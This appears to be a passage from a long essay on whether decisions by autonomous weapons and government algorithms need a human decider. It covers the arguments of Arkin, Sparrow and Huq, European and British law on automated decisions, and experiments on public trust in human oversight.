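The obvious reply is that a description omits things. A soldier who fits it may be badly wounded or trying to surrender. Sparrow points out that it may be very hard for a computer to tell an unconscious soldier from one lying in ambush, and that a warship with its guns destroyed can look the same on radar as one that can still fight. This is a serious practical problem, but it doesn't answer Davidovic, who assumes that the information is equally good in both cases. The information isn't equally good if the operator can see that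 a soldier is wounded and the system can't.

An operator who knows only those four facts treats the man as a member of a class, just as the system does, though the class happens to have only one member. So a defender can't distinguish the operator from the system by saying that the operator considers the man as an individual. The sniper does better because he has more information, since he can see the man's face and what he is doing.

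The most promising reply is that approving a target description in advance removes the chance to refuse a particular killing. An operator who picks out one man can still hold fire out of mercy, or because the killing suddenly seems pointless. Someone who approved a description last week can't, even if their information was just as good. One approval can also cover any number of deaths. If 300 people fit the description, a person has made one decision where the operator would have had to make 300. An army could reduce this problem by limiting how many times the weapon may fire before someone has to approve the description again.

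Anyone who considers an opportunity for mercy essential also has to object to much of modern warfare, because the artillery crew has little more opportunity for it than the person who approved the description. Davidovic therefore seems right that an autonomous weapon is no worse than artillery in this respect. She is less convincing when the weapon replaces someone like the sniper, who can see the target and has time to change his mind.

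### Arkin's case for machine restraint

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, argues that refusing to use autonomous weapons could be unethical. According to Battaglia, Arkin claims these weapons could keep soldiers out of danger, aim more precisely, work without fatigue or stress, and follow the laws of war more consistently. The example of the frightened soldier supports his view best, because a robot has no life to protect and could wait until the running man's intentions were clear.

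According to *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems*, Arkin asks only that a robot behave better than the average soldier, not that it be morally perfect. He relies mainly on a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. The survey shows that the human standard is lower than armies like to admit, but it doesn't show that a robot could meet it.

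Arkin described his own design to Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*. Its main safeguard is an "ethical governor", a final stage that permits or forbids firing. It blocks attacks on civilians or people who have surrendered, attacks outside a permitted zone, and attacks that would damage a mosque or church. It also estimates the harm to the surroundings and compares it with the target's military importance, which a human has assigned. If an attack does more damage than predicted, a component modelled on guilt makes the robot less likely to fire in similar circumstances, until it eventually stops attacking altogether.

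The design was a prototype that Arkin's team tested in simulations and did not intend for use in war. Arkin would restrict such robots to narrow tasks, such as clearing a building or countering snipers, in high-intensity wars between states. He would not use them against insurgents hiding among civilians. He also ruled out letting the robots learn in the field, because he feared one might add to its list of targets. Sparrow partly agrees. He thinks machines might reliably identify submarines, aircraft or tanks in a limited area, but expects them to struggle in cities for the foreseeable future.

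Sparrow also rejects Arkin's standard. If a soldier negligently killed two civilians for every ten combatants, it would be no excuse that others typically killed three. Sparrow thinks we should demand perfect compliance from people even though they rarely achieve it, and that we can't excuse a machine by pointing to human failures. This is a convincing reply to a soldier who wants to avoid blame, but a commander choosing between soldiers and robots isn't asking for an excuse. If soldiers would wrongly kill 30 civilians in an operation and robots would wrongly kill 20, and the operation will go ahead either way, choosing soldiers means ten more civilians die.

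Some defenders of robotic weapons add that civilians would choose them. One scholar has argued that people in Pakistan's tribal areas preferred American drone strikes to operations by the Pakistani army, which did more damage. Sparrow replies that people who must choose between two risks haven't freely consented to either. That seems right, but their preference is still evidence about which option is worse for them.

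Arkin's argument and the dignity argument also concern different people. If Arkin is right, robots would mainly benefit civilians who would otherwise be killed by mistake. The dignity argument mostly concerns enemy soldiers, whom the army is permitted to kill anyway. An army that refused to use a more accurate robot would therefore put civilians at greater risk so that enemy soldiers could be killed in a more respectful way. Some defenders of dignity may accept this, but it is hard to justify if many more civilians would die.

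### A hurried approver or a ban

A human in the loop does not necessarily meet the objection, even though someone who understands killing then makes the final decision. The Strategy Bridge suggests that people who act on a system's output maintain respect for those affected, to the extent that the decision is still theirs. Suppose, though, that an operator sees a marker on a map and a message that the target is 94% likely to be an enemy fighter, and presses "approve" three seconds later. The operator is capable of mercy but has seen nothing that could prompt it, and approves the killing only because the system recommended it. They haven't considered the man as a person any more than the artillery crew has.

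In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asks Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon kills. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to urgent defence. The group argues that an operator with less time can become a rubber stamp. Five seconds is not enough time to consider whether a man needs to die, though it may be enough to notice a school bus. A longer delay wouldn't help an operator who saw only a marker on a map.

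Arkin has suggested that a person could monitor the robot's ethical reasoning and intervene, and others have proposed that it contact an operator when it meets a case it can't resolve. Sparrow objects that this would sacrifice speed and the ability to work without radio contact, which are two of the main reasons for wanting an autonomous weapon. He also argues that recognizing a morally difficult case takes moral judgment, so we can't trust a machine to identify such cases if we can't trust it to resolve them.

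So the dignity argument gives little support to a rule that requires only approval. It supports a stricter rule for planned attacks, under which someone must look at evidence about the particular people, have time to think about them and be free to refuse. Where that is impossible, it supports not using the weapon against people. Sparrow therefore calls for a treaty ban. Miller would prohibit weapons with no human in or on the loop, but might allow, under strict conditions, some that act while a person supervises. According to A News, the campaign Stop Killer Robots, like the Red Cross, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people.

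Such a ban would still allow a ship to shoot down missiles by itself, but attacks on other objects are harder to judge. Davidovic mentions Harpy, an Israeli weapon that circles over an area and attacks enemy radars without further instructions. It doesn't target people, but it may kill the radar operators. An autonomous weapon that destroys a tank will usually kill some of the crew. The ban would protect a soldier on foot but not the same soldier inside the tank, and anyone who defends it on grounds of dignity would have to explain why only the first death is disrespectful. Nagel's principle might help if the crew's deaths were a side effect, but an army that attacks a crewed tank usually expects to kill the people inside, and may intend to.

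## Whether decisions of public power need a human decider

A court can imprison someone, a benefits office can stop their income, and an immigration authority can remove them from the country. Whoever makes such a decision needs both the ability to make it well and the right to make it. If an impostor in a judge's robe announced the same sentence the judge would have chosen, the defendant would not have to serve it. Software might also lack the right to sentence people, even if it chose better sentences than judges do.

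A legislature could solve the legal part of this problem by authorizing the software, but it would still have to ask whether some decisions are legitimate only when a person makes them. Chesterman grants that an algorithm may be fair and consistent where similar cases should be treated alike, but warns that using one to decide people's rights risks treating them purely as means. This warning resembles the dignity objection to autonomous weapons. It doesn't explain why an official would have a better claim to decide than the algorithm.

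### Role-reversibility

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), the American law professors Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson accept that people can catch errors that machines miss, some of them disastrous, but expect that this argument for human judgment "will wear thin as technology evolves". They want a reason that would still hold if machines made better decisions. They argue that those who judge in a democracy should be liable to face judgment themselves, which they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour this year could be the defendant next year. They think this makes judgment a form of self-rule.

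The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens of a democracy are equals, so nobody should have the power to judge others while being exempt from such judgment.
2. Some public decisions, such as whether to convict, require judgment and not just the application of a fixed rule.
3. Whoever makes those decisions must therefore be liable to face similar ones.
4. A machine is not liable in this way, because no court can imprison it and no benefits office can take away its income.
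5. A machine should therefore not make those decisions, even if it would make them more accurately than a person.

This argument passes the equal-performance test if role-reversibility matters for its own sake. Role-reversibility might instead matter because jurors who can imagine themselves on trial are more careful or more merciful. In that case its value lies in better outcomes, and equally careful and merciful software would do just as well.

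The most doubtful step is from equality among citizens to the requirement that whoever decides could also face such a decision. If a legislature adopts sentencing software, the legislators, programmers and voters may all have to face its decisions one day. Only the software is exempt, and it isn't a citizen who outranks the others. A defender of role-reversibility could reply that these people only made a policy, and that none of them looked at this defendant and decided she should go to prison. That reply works only if the policy leaves something to decide about her.

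### From the jury room to the border

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's main example is the criminal jury, which fits well because jurors come from the community and return to it after the trial. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think role-reversibility explains some of the jury's core features and is among the best reasons to keep it, though they don't claim it is why juries arose. Role-reversibility also gives a reason to criticize real juries. Many American states bar people with felony convictions from serving, which excludes some of the people who know most about facing judgment.

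A judge can face judgment too, for example by being tried before a colleague for drunk driving. But a judge who merely signs what the software recommends doesn't satisfy role-reversibility, because the person who could face judgment isn't the one exercising it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court considered a related worry in 2016, when Eric Loomis objected to a judge's use of a commercial risk score in sentencing him. The court allowed such scores, but not as the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The legal scholar Aziz Huq, in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), interprets the ruling as requiring a human judge in the loop. But a judge who agreed with every score could still comply with the ruling by mentioning other factors.

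Role-reversibility gives no reason, however, to have an official approve an income tax calculation. If the rate is 20% on everything above 12,000, software can calculate that someone who earns 30,000 owes 3,600 without anyone exercising judgment about them, and the legislators who set the rate pay the tax too. Finnish law draws a similar line, allowing public authorities to automate only decisions that need no case-by-case discretion. But if the taxpayer files late and claims to have a reasonable excuse, someone has to judge the excuse, so the argument can apply to one part of a process and not to another.

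Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's argument is harder to apply to a benefits office. An official with a secure job and a large inheritance might decide whether claimants are too ill to work. The same rules would apply to her if she became poor and ill, but she almost certainly won't claim benefits. If role-reversibility requires only that the rules would apply to her, it is a merely formal equality, like that of a law forbidding rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges. If it requires a realistic chance that she will become a claimant, she fails the test nearly as badly as the software does. On that reading, keeping a human decider would not be enough, and the office should recruit people who have lived on benefits.

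Immigration officers may fail both versions of role-reversibility. Most are citizens of the country they work for, and a democracy normally can't deport its own citizens, so these officers could never trade places with the people whose cases they decide. One could reply that citizens owe self-rule only to each other, but then the argument doesn't cover migrants, who are especially exposed to the state's power and usually can't vote. Role-reversibility seems a good reason to keep juries, but a much weaker reason to keep a human official in every office that decides about people's lives.

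### Reasons for the person affected

In 2016, Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care to give disabled people. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, had been receiving 56 hours a week, and the algorithm allotted her 32. Lecher (2018) reported in The Verge's *What Happens When an Algorithm Cuts Your Health Care* that nobody explained the cut to her. The assessor who visited her home only asked questions and entered the answers into a computer. A lawsuit later revealed that the software handled cerebral palsy incorrectly.

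Giving reasons might have helped someone find the mistake sooner. The state arguably owed Dobbs reasons even if 32 hours had been correct, because people should be able to see what is supposed to justify a decision they have to live with. Telling her how much weight the software gives to help with bathing would explain the number without justifying it. She would also need to know why people with her needs should get 32 hours, and how she could show that she needed more.

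It isn't obvious that a human has to provide this. Huq notes that human decisions are often opaque too, and that a defendant without legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. Juries, which best satisfy role-reversibility, do worst at explaining their decisions because they usually give no reasons for their verdicts. Language models, by contrast, can write fluent reasons for almost anything, including decisions they made on other grounds, which people also do.

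Official reasons are valuable because the state can be held to them. If a benefits office sends someone a letter saying it cut her care because she can cook for herself, she can prove that she can't, and a court can overturn the decision. The next claimant who can't cook can cite the same letter. This could work even if software drafted the letter, as long as the office had to defend the reasons in it. So the duty to give reasons requires an institution to answer for each decision, but perhaps doesn't require a person to make it.

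### Judgment of the individual case

A different complaint is that the software considered only a category the person belongs to, not the person. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, connects this with individual justice, the idea that each case should be assessed on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. He argues that only human judgment can meaningfully serve individual justice.

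Suppose 100 prisoners apply for parole, each with a risk score meaning that 70% of similar people reoffend. About 30 of them would not reoffend, and each of those 30 could say that the score describes other people. More data would sort the prisoners into smaller groups, but the prediction would still rest on what others did. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that every data-driven rule has exceptions, who are exceptions through no fault of their own. Adding data or slightly changing what the rule aims for can change who the exceptions are, often unpredictably. A decision-maker therefore shouldn't presume that a rule suits a particular person when the risk of harm is high.

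But people generalize too. A parole board member who thinks a prisoner will cope because he has a job and a home to go to is relying on what happened to other prisoners. It's hard to see how anyone could predict behaviour without generalizing, so individual justice can't be a standard for predictions. It makes more sense as a standard for deciding whether a rule should apply to someone. For example, a benefits office might cut a man's payments because he missed an appointment while he was in hospital with his daughter. An official who reads his explanation can see that the penalty was meant for people who don't bother to come.

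Older software could not have taken the letter into account unless it had a field for sick children. Current language models can read the letter and identify why it matters. If the man only needs a decision that responds to his circumstances, a machine may soon be able to make it. Binns's claim holds without qualification only if the man is also owed another person's attention.

Police work also raises the problem of deciding which cases are alike. Two men might each have three arrests, but one lives in a neighbourhood that the police patrol every night and the other in one they rarely visit. Risk software that counts arrests will treat the two men alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach, in *Proceed with Caution*, argue that relying on algorithms alone is procedurally unjust when society is already unjust in such ways. A person could notice that the arrests mean different things, although an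 officer who has spent years in the heavily patrolled neighbourhood might be the least likely to notice.

Binns raises two difficulties for his own view. Individual justice has to coexist with consistency and non-discrimination, but an official who makes an exception for one father may refuse it to the next. Organizations may also apply human judgment unevenly. If officials look only at borderline scores, someone who scores 71 gets individual attention and someone who scores 95 gets none, even if the latter has the better excuse.

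### Huq's objection

Huq considers four possible grounds for a general right to a human decision: accuracy, the affected person's interests in taking part and giving reasons, defects in how machines decide, and wider effects on society. He finds that none supports such a right. He is writing about decisions the state makes in large numbers and can predict from past data, such as welfare eligibility, bail and the predictive part of sentencing.

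He thinks machines will often make fewer errors than people in these tasks. He cites a study of domestic violence cases which estimated that machine predictions could cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%. In the bail trial that Ben-Michael describes, however, replacing the judge with the tested algorithms would have made decisions worse. Whether or not machines are more accurate, a right based only on accuracy would fail the equal-performance test.

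Huq also discusses the American federal sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. Judges had to follow them until 2005, when the Supreme Court made them advisory. Differences in sentencing between judges then grew, and one study estimated that a defendant assigned to a harsh judge could serve six months longer. Some studies also found that racial disparities increased. This is good evidence that human discretion can make the law less equal, but it doesn't show that the guidelines produced the right sentences, because a rule can be consistently too harsh.

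Huq also does not accept that a human decider always shows more respect. An official may dislike someone or judge them hastily. A claimant who has to describe incontinence to a stranger might prefer to fill in a form that only software reads.

His most important argument concerns review on request, which seems at first as though it could only help. Suppose software refuses 2,000 benefit claims, 200 of them wrongly. A reviewer reverses 70% of the wrong refusals that reach them, and by mistake also reverses 15% of the correct ones. If 120 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, along with 360 of the others, the reviewer corrects 84 errors and makes 54 new ones. Errors fall from 200 to 170. But if only 50 of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, the reviewer corrects 35 errors and still makes 54, so errors rise to 219. (These numbers are invented.)

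The reviewer and the software are the same in both cases, and only the people who appeal differ. Huq expects wealth and education to predict who appeals. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* gives the example of exam grades. If appeals come mainly from wealthy parents whose children rightly got low marks, flawed human reviewers may raise those marks and increase the total number of errors.

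The calculation gives a wrongful payment the same weight as a wrongful refusal, which is hard to accept when the refused claimant can't buy food. In the example with 50 justified appeals, review does more good than harm if a wrongful refusal is more than about 1.5 times as bad as a wrongful payment. So the objection is stronger against appeals over bail, where a mistaken release can lead to a violent crime, than against appeals over small welfare payments.

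Huq proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead of a right to a human decision. People could enforce this right in court, and it would cover due process, privacy and equality. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* sums up his position as a right to better decisions, whether humans or machines make them. He applies this to Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who lost out on federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. One conscientious person who looked into the result found the mistake. Huq thinks Taylor's main complaint should be about a flawed system, because every system makes some errors and a better one would protect more people than a clerk could.

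But Taylor needs somewhere to live before anyone improves the software. A human check is also likely to work well in her case, because a clerk can compare a name and date of birth with a record without having to make better predictions than an algorithm.

Huq partly agrees with Brennan-Marquez and Henderson. He would not let machines make ethical or otherwise morally charged judgments, which covers much of what a jury does. He also doesn't find it compelling that a state is legitimate only if people personally take part in its decisions about them, but he admits that he can't fully answer that claim. They disagree mainly about decisions that look like predictions. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations, which people who point to human flaws overlook. Bail decisions support their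 view, because a court that knows someone has a 20% chance of committing a crime still has to decide whether that risk justifies locking up someone who hasn't been convicted.

### Whether a right to contest is enough

Even if machines are allowed to make the first decision, people might still have a right to challenge it. In *The Right to Contest AI*, Kaminski and Urban (2021) argue for such a right, modelled on due process. They would add it to the rules on design and testing that dominate American proposals, so their approach could both help Taylor and repair the system that failed her. Officials may also learn from successful challenges what to repair.

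A right to contest decisions could address much of the concern behind the other arguments. The office has to give reasons, because nobody can challenge a decision they don't understand. Someone considers the father's letter about the hospital. If a person hears the challenge, that person could also face similar decisions, at least formally. The human is then out of the loop for most decisions but available to anyone who objects.

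A right to human review after the decision would not satisfy someone who thinks that only a person may impose the burden in the first place. A defendant would be in prison on a machine's authority until a human looked at the case. The right also leaves the work of challenging a decision to those who may be least able to do it. Australia's Robo-debt programme expected people to produce old payslips to prove that they owed nothing, and some paid money they didn't owe. A government can reduce this problem by delaying the penalty until the time for objecting has passed, or by having an official check every refusal, as New Zealand's accident insurer planned to do.

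Whether a human must hear a challenge to an automated decision depends on what the challenge is for. If it is meant to find errors, a second, independent program might do better than a human, though rerunning the same program on the same data would be useless. But a claimant whom a program has already turned down may reasonably want to argue with someone who has the authority to change how the rule is applied.

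### What European and British law ask of the human

Human oversight has become a central part of efforts around the world to regulate government algorithms, according to *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021). *Proceduralizing control and discretion* finds that legal decision-making rests on the assumptions that human discretion brings proportionality and common sense, that people prevent gross miscarriages of justice, and that meeting a person is essential to feeling heard.

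Since 2018, **Article 22 of the GDPR**, the European Union's data protection regulation, has given people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right doesn't apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that national or EU law authorizes. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

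These safeguards aim mainly to let people contest decisions. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* describes the right to human intervention as effectively a mandate for a human in the loop, but a person who steps in only on request, after the decision, has not approved it beforehand. The general right to avoid automated decisions also suggests a concern with dignity, since it applies however accurate the software is. That concern is older than the GDPR. Since 1978, French law has barred courts from basing a judgment of someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality.

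The article gives people limited protection against the state, because public authorities can rely on a law that authorizes the automated decision. That law must contain suitable safeguards. The regulation's preamble lists human intervention as one of the required safeguards, but the article doesn't expressly require it. Police and prosecutors fall under a separate directive.

The word "solely" creates another gap. From 2015 to 2020, the British Home Office used software that sorted visa applications into green, amber and red, partly by nationality. Officers gave red applications more scrutiny and made the final decisions, so the refusals were not solely automated. The Home Office dropped the software when campaigners sued. European regulators say that human involvement must be more than token. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision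 if a lender draws strongly on it. The same reasoning might apply to a colour code that an officer nearly always follows.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act has a different purpose, which is to "prevent or minimise the risks to health, safety or fundamental rights". It requires developers to design high-risk systems, including many used for public benefits, policing, migration and courts, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard it, and stop the system.

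Article 14 is mostly about error and harm, and a human on the loop can often satisfy it. It is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Governments can waive this requirement if they consider it disproportionate in policing and migration, where a mistaken match may do the most damage. Another part of the Act addresses contestability by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions. The idea that only a person has the authority to judge appears most clearly in the preamble, which states that the final decision in court must remain a human one, but a preamble doesn't create duties by itself.

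Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed it. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), it will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as benefits and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

**The United Kingdom** kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose main rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, organizations may generally make significant decisions by software alone. They must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention. The old restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A claim for disability benefits would therefore usually get the stricter protection, while a claim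 that depended only on income might not.

The British rules are almost entirely about people's ability to contest decisions. They largely drop the presumption that a person should make the decision, which was the part of Article 22 closest to dignity. They define a solely automated decision more clearly than the European text does, as one without "meaningful human involvement", so a decision is still covered if a person approves it without reviewing it. But ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful, and a government that wanted to automate more decisions could set a low standard.

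## Whether a human's presence earns public trust

Governments that promise to keep people involved in automated decisions usually hope the public will accept those decisions more readily. Researchers can test this by describing the same decision to different groups, telling some that a person made it and others that software did, and asking how fair it was. If the groups are large and similar, a difference in their answers shows the effect of having a human decide.

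Courts care about fairness ratings partly because people are more likely to obey a court they consider fair. But the ratings don't show whether a decision deserves trust, which depends on what the human in the loop actually does.

### Robot judges

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia, 2022) reports two experiments of this kind with a large sample of Americans. The researchers described cases decided by a human or an algorithm, and varied whether the judge held a hearing and whether people could understand the decision. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023) lists three of the cases: a consumer wanted a refund for a damaged camera, a defendant sought bail, and another defendant awaited sentencing for manslaughter. All three lost, which makes the test more useful because people who win have less reason to question the procedure.

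Participants rated human judges as fairer than AI judges. But a hearing raised the ratings of both, and understandable decisions also narrowed the gap. An AI judge that gave people a hearing was rated about as fair as a human judge who didn't. A court could therefore seem fairer without adding a human. Because only the AI judge in this comparison gave a hearing, the result doesn't show that people are indifferent to who judges them.

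Chen and colleagues also looked at which beliefs went along with the gap. Doubts about whether the machine was accurate and had considered the case thoroughly mattered more than beliefs that it couldn't understand defendants or let them have their say. If those doubts explain the gap, much of the preference for human judges is a belief about performance, and it could fade if people saw good evidence that the machine made fewer mistakes. However, the analysis was exploratory, and the researchers didn't assign people their beliefs, so someone who dislikes robot judges for another reason may also assume that they are inaccurate.

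### A brief look and a thorough one

The usual proposal for courts is that software recommends and a human judge decides; few governments propose to replace judges entirely. In *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested how people see this combination of software and judge. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who reviewed the algorithm's recommendation. The descriptions also varied whether the human judge reviewed the case briefly or thoroughly, according to NJB's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, which announces a seminar on an earlier version of the work.

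Adding a human with the final say eliminated the gap in perceived fairness, even when that person barely scrutinized the recommendation. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. Chen and colleagues warn that a court could use nominal oversight to make a flawed algorithm look legitimate.

Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, similarly found that people thought AI judges followed a less fair procedure and treated the parties less fairly than human judges did. People rated joint human-AI decisions much like human ones. The paper concludes that human oversight "remains critical". That is right if the aim is to make decisions seem fair, but it doesn't establish how much oversight a court should provide.

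Results are somewhat different in public administration. In *Fair governance with humans and machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked participants to rate the fairness of different ways of making decisions about policing, school admissions and where to settle refugees. The options were full human discretion, full automation, and machine predictions with either high or low human involvement. Participants rated machine predictions with high human involvement fairest and full automation least fair. Beliefs about accuracy explained part of the difference.

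Here people preferred a machine with a closely involved human even to a human alone, which makes sense if they expect the two to correct each other, though the experiments on diagnosis suggest that this expectation is often too optimistic. People also seem to have cared how involved the human was. Neither study settles why, but people may have such a strong image of judges as careful that they keep it even when they read that a judge only glanced at the file, while they give an anonymous official less credit.

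These participants all read about someone else's case. A defendant who learned that a judge had spent half a minute on a recommendation to imprison him might be much less satisfied than someone who read about it in a survey. The results are better evidence of how the public would see an automated court than of how the people it sentenced would see it.

### Doctors, cars and weapons

Some medical research measures what people do as well as what they say. In *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge offered more than 200 students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would make the diagnosis, and about 26% when a computer would. Other experiments in the paper suggest that people resist medical AI partly because they think it will overlook what is unique about them. The resistance disappeared when the AI only supported a doctor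 who made the decision.

A difference of 14 percentage points is large for a free test with little at stake. It doesn't show how people would behave if they were seriously ill and the computer were clearly better, but some surveys also suggest a preference for humans. In *Robophobia*, the law professor Andrew Keane Woods reports studies in which patients would pay significantly more for a human, and preferred one even when told that the human was less effective.

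He also cites surveys on driving. More than three quarters of American drivers said they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving car, and one study suggests that people would accept such cars only if they were 90% safer than current human drivers. About 40,000 people die on American roads each year, so replacing every driver with a self-driving car that was 80% safer would save about 32,000 lives a year and still not meet that standard. These surveys cover self-driving cars in general, so they don't measure how much a safety driver would reassure people.

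Opposition to autonomous weapons is also widespread. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots commissioned the polling company Ipsos to survey people in 28 countries. In the results, published in 2021, 61% of respondents opposed weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and about one in five supported them. When asked why, 66% of opponents said such weapons would cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill, and 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable.

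This looks different from the robot-judge experiments, where doubts about accuracy mattered most. Better weapons wouldn't satisfy someone who really thinks that a machine should never kill. But it is easy to tick a moral reason on a list, and a poll doesn't test whether people would hold to it if the alternative to autonomous weapons killed more civilians. In a 2016 survey experiment, the political scientist Michael Horowitz found that Americans became more supportive of such weapons if other countries or armed groups were developing them. The Ipsos question also contrasted full autonomy with human control, so it doesn't show whether an operator with three seconds to press "approve" would reassure people.

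### Woods's case against robophobia

Woods thinks the preference for human deciders is mostly a bias, which he calls robophobia. He worries that people suffer when they reject a machine that would have made fewer mistakes. He cites experiments in which people who saw an algorithm make an error lost almost all confidence in it, although they forgave similar errors by humans. Judges in a survey assigned more responsibility to an autonomous vehicle than to a human driver for the same conduct, and awarded its victim more money.

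Woods thinks people ask whether a machine ever fails when they should ask how it compares with the alternative. Amazon developed hiring software that favoured men for engineering jobs, and dropped it before the story came out in 2018. Woods says none of the news reports he read gave evidence that the software was worse than the people it would have replaced. The press treated its bias as enough reason to drop it, though human screeners have biases too.

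Woods accepts that people may choose a friendly doctor who makes more mistakes if the choice affects only themselves, but he thinks few choices are like that. He imagines a man called Alfred, who picks a human doctor for his child as well as himself, insists on driving although he overestimates his ability, and ignores his bank's software when he decides on loans. Much of the harm falls on other people. This is a strong reply to a government that says it must keep a human decider because voters like it, since the arrangement that reassures voters may keep a defendant in jail for an extra month.

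Some of the evidence in *Robophobia* is weaker than the argument. Tesla reported one crash per 3.34 million miles with its driver assistance on, which Woods compares with one per 492,000 miles for all American traffic. But people use that assistance mostly on motorways, where crashes are rarer, and a human is supposed to be watching, so the comparison is little evidence of how safely a machine drives alone. Woods also repeats an early police statement that nobody could have avoided the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg. Federal investigators later found that an attentive driver probably could have.

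In a survey of more than 2,000 patients, only 36% would consent to robot-assisted surgery. In most such operations, a surgeon controls the instruments throughout. Patients who refuse are therefore usually turning down surgery controlled by a human because the equipment makes it look as if no human is in control.

### Reasonable distrust

Woods himself gives good reasons to distrust some machines. A system can improve the average and still harm a particular group. Driverless cars might reduce a country's road deaths from 1,000 to 700 but increase cyclist deaths from 50 to 90. Cyclists would then have a legitimate complaint that the total doesn't show. Woods also worries about the companies that own the machines. If Facebook offered an excellent tool for broadening people's reading, users could reasonably suspect that the company mainly wanted them to depend on Facebook. People also sometimes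 trust machines too much, so a little suspicion may help.

Another reason is that most people can't check the claim that a machine is better. A patient who hears that software outperforms doctors often hears it from the company that sells the software or the hospital that bought it. Patients know more about doctors, who can be sued and can lose their licences. A patient who hasn't been given good evidence that a machine is better can sensibly refuse it, even if it is. Independent tests would help such a patient more than a lesson about bias.

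This makes some of the remedies in *Robophobia* look questionable. Woods discusses giving machines human characteristics and mentions a suggestion that algorithms pause before they answer, as if they were thinking. He also notes that people trust an algorithm more when they have even slight control over it. All these methods would increase trust in bad algorithms as well as good ones.

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that we should aim for well-placed trust, meaning trust in people and institutions that deserve it, rather than for more trust. One test of whether trust is well placed is whether it would fall if the system got worse. The trust that participants reported in experiments on hybrid courts does badly on this test. If they rate a brief review as highly as a thorough one, a court could cut its reviews from an hour to a minute without losing their confidence.

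The partial effect among Black liberals may be an exception. People who think human judges treat them unfairly have less reason to feel reassured when a human judge reviews an algorithm. Woods points out that groups with a history of mistreatment might distrust new technology for similar reasons, or might prefer a machine to prejudiced people. The experiments don't establish which beliefs caused the effect.

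### Appearing to be in the loop

A human can be in the loop without appearing to be, and can appear to be without having any influence. Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser (2019), in *Strange Loops*, treat these as two separate questions. They count a human as actually in the loop only if a machine does the initial sorting and the human has meaningful influence over particular cases. Programmers don't count, because affected people deal with the system only after the programmers have finished. The two questions give four combinations:

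| | Human has influence | Human has no influence |
|---|---|---|
| **Human appears involved** | Manifest humanity: a doctor uses a scan to make a diagnosis | Skeuomorphic humanity: a clerk can only repeat what the computer decided |
| **Human does not appear involved** | Faux automation: workers secretly read receipts for a "smart" expenses app | Full automation: a machine draws lottery numbers |

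A skeuomorph is a feature that a new design copies from an old one although it no longer has a function, such as the shutter click of a phone camera. The click is harmless and tells people that someone has taken a picture. A clerk with no power to change a decision is a skeuomorph that can do more damage, because someone may spend an hour pleading with the clerk instead of filing an appeal. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this a bait-and-switch, since the clerk calms people down without offering them any real recourse.

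Hiding human involvement causes different problems. Users of the expenses app Expensify were dismayed to learn that strangers had read their receipts, which often contain private information. People who believe that software removes posts from a social network may demand better software when overworked reviewers are making the mistakes. It is also easier for companies to pay such workers badly when customers don't know they exist.

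A single system can mislead people about both the presence and the absence of a human. In 2018, Google demonstrated Duplex, an assistant that phoned businesses to make bookings and sounded human, with pauses and "mm-hmm"s. Duplex did not tell the people who answered that they were talking to a machine. Google later acknowledged that humans started about 25% of the calls and stepped in during about 15% of those the automated system started.

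The harm extends beyond the people who deal with the system to voters, who have to decide whether they want software to handle bail or benefits at all. If every decision seems to come from an official, they may not realize that the question has arisen. And if the system works badly, they can't tell whether to ask for better software, more powerful officials or both.

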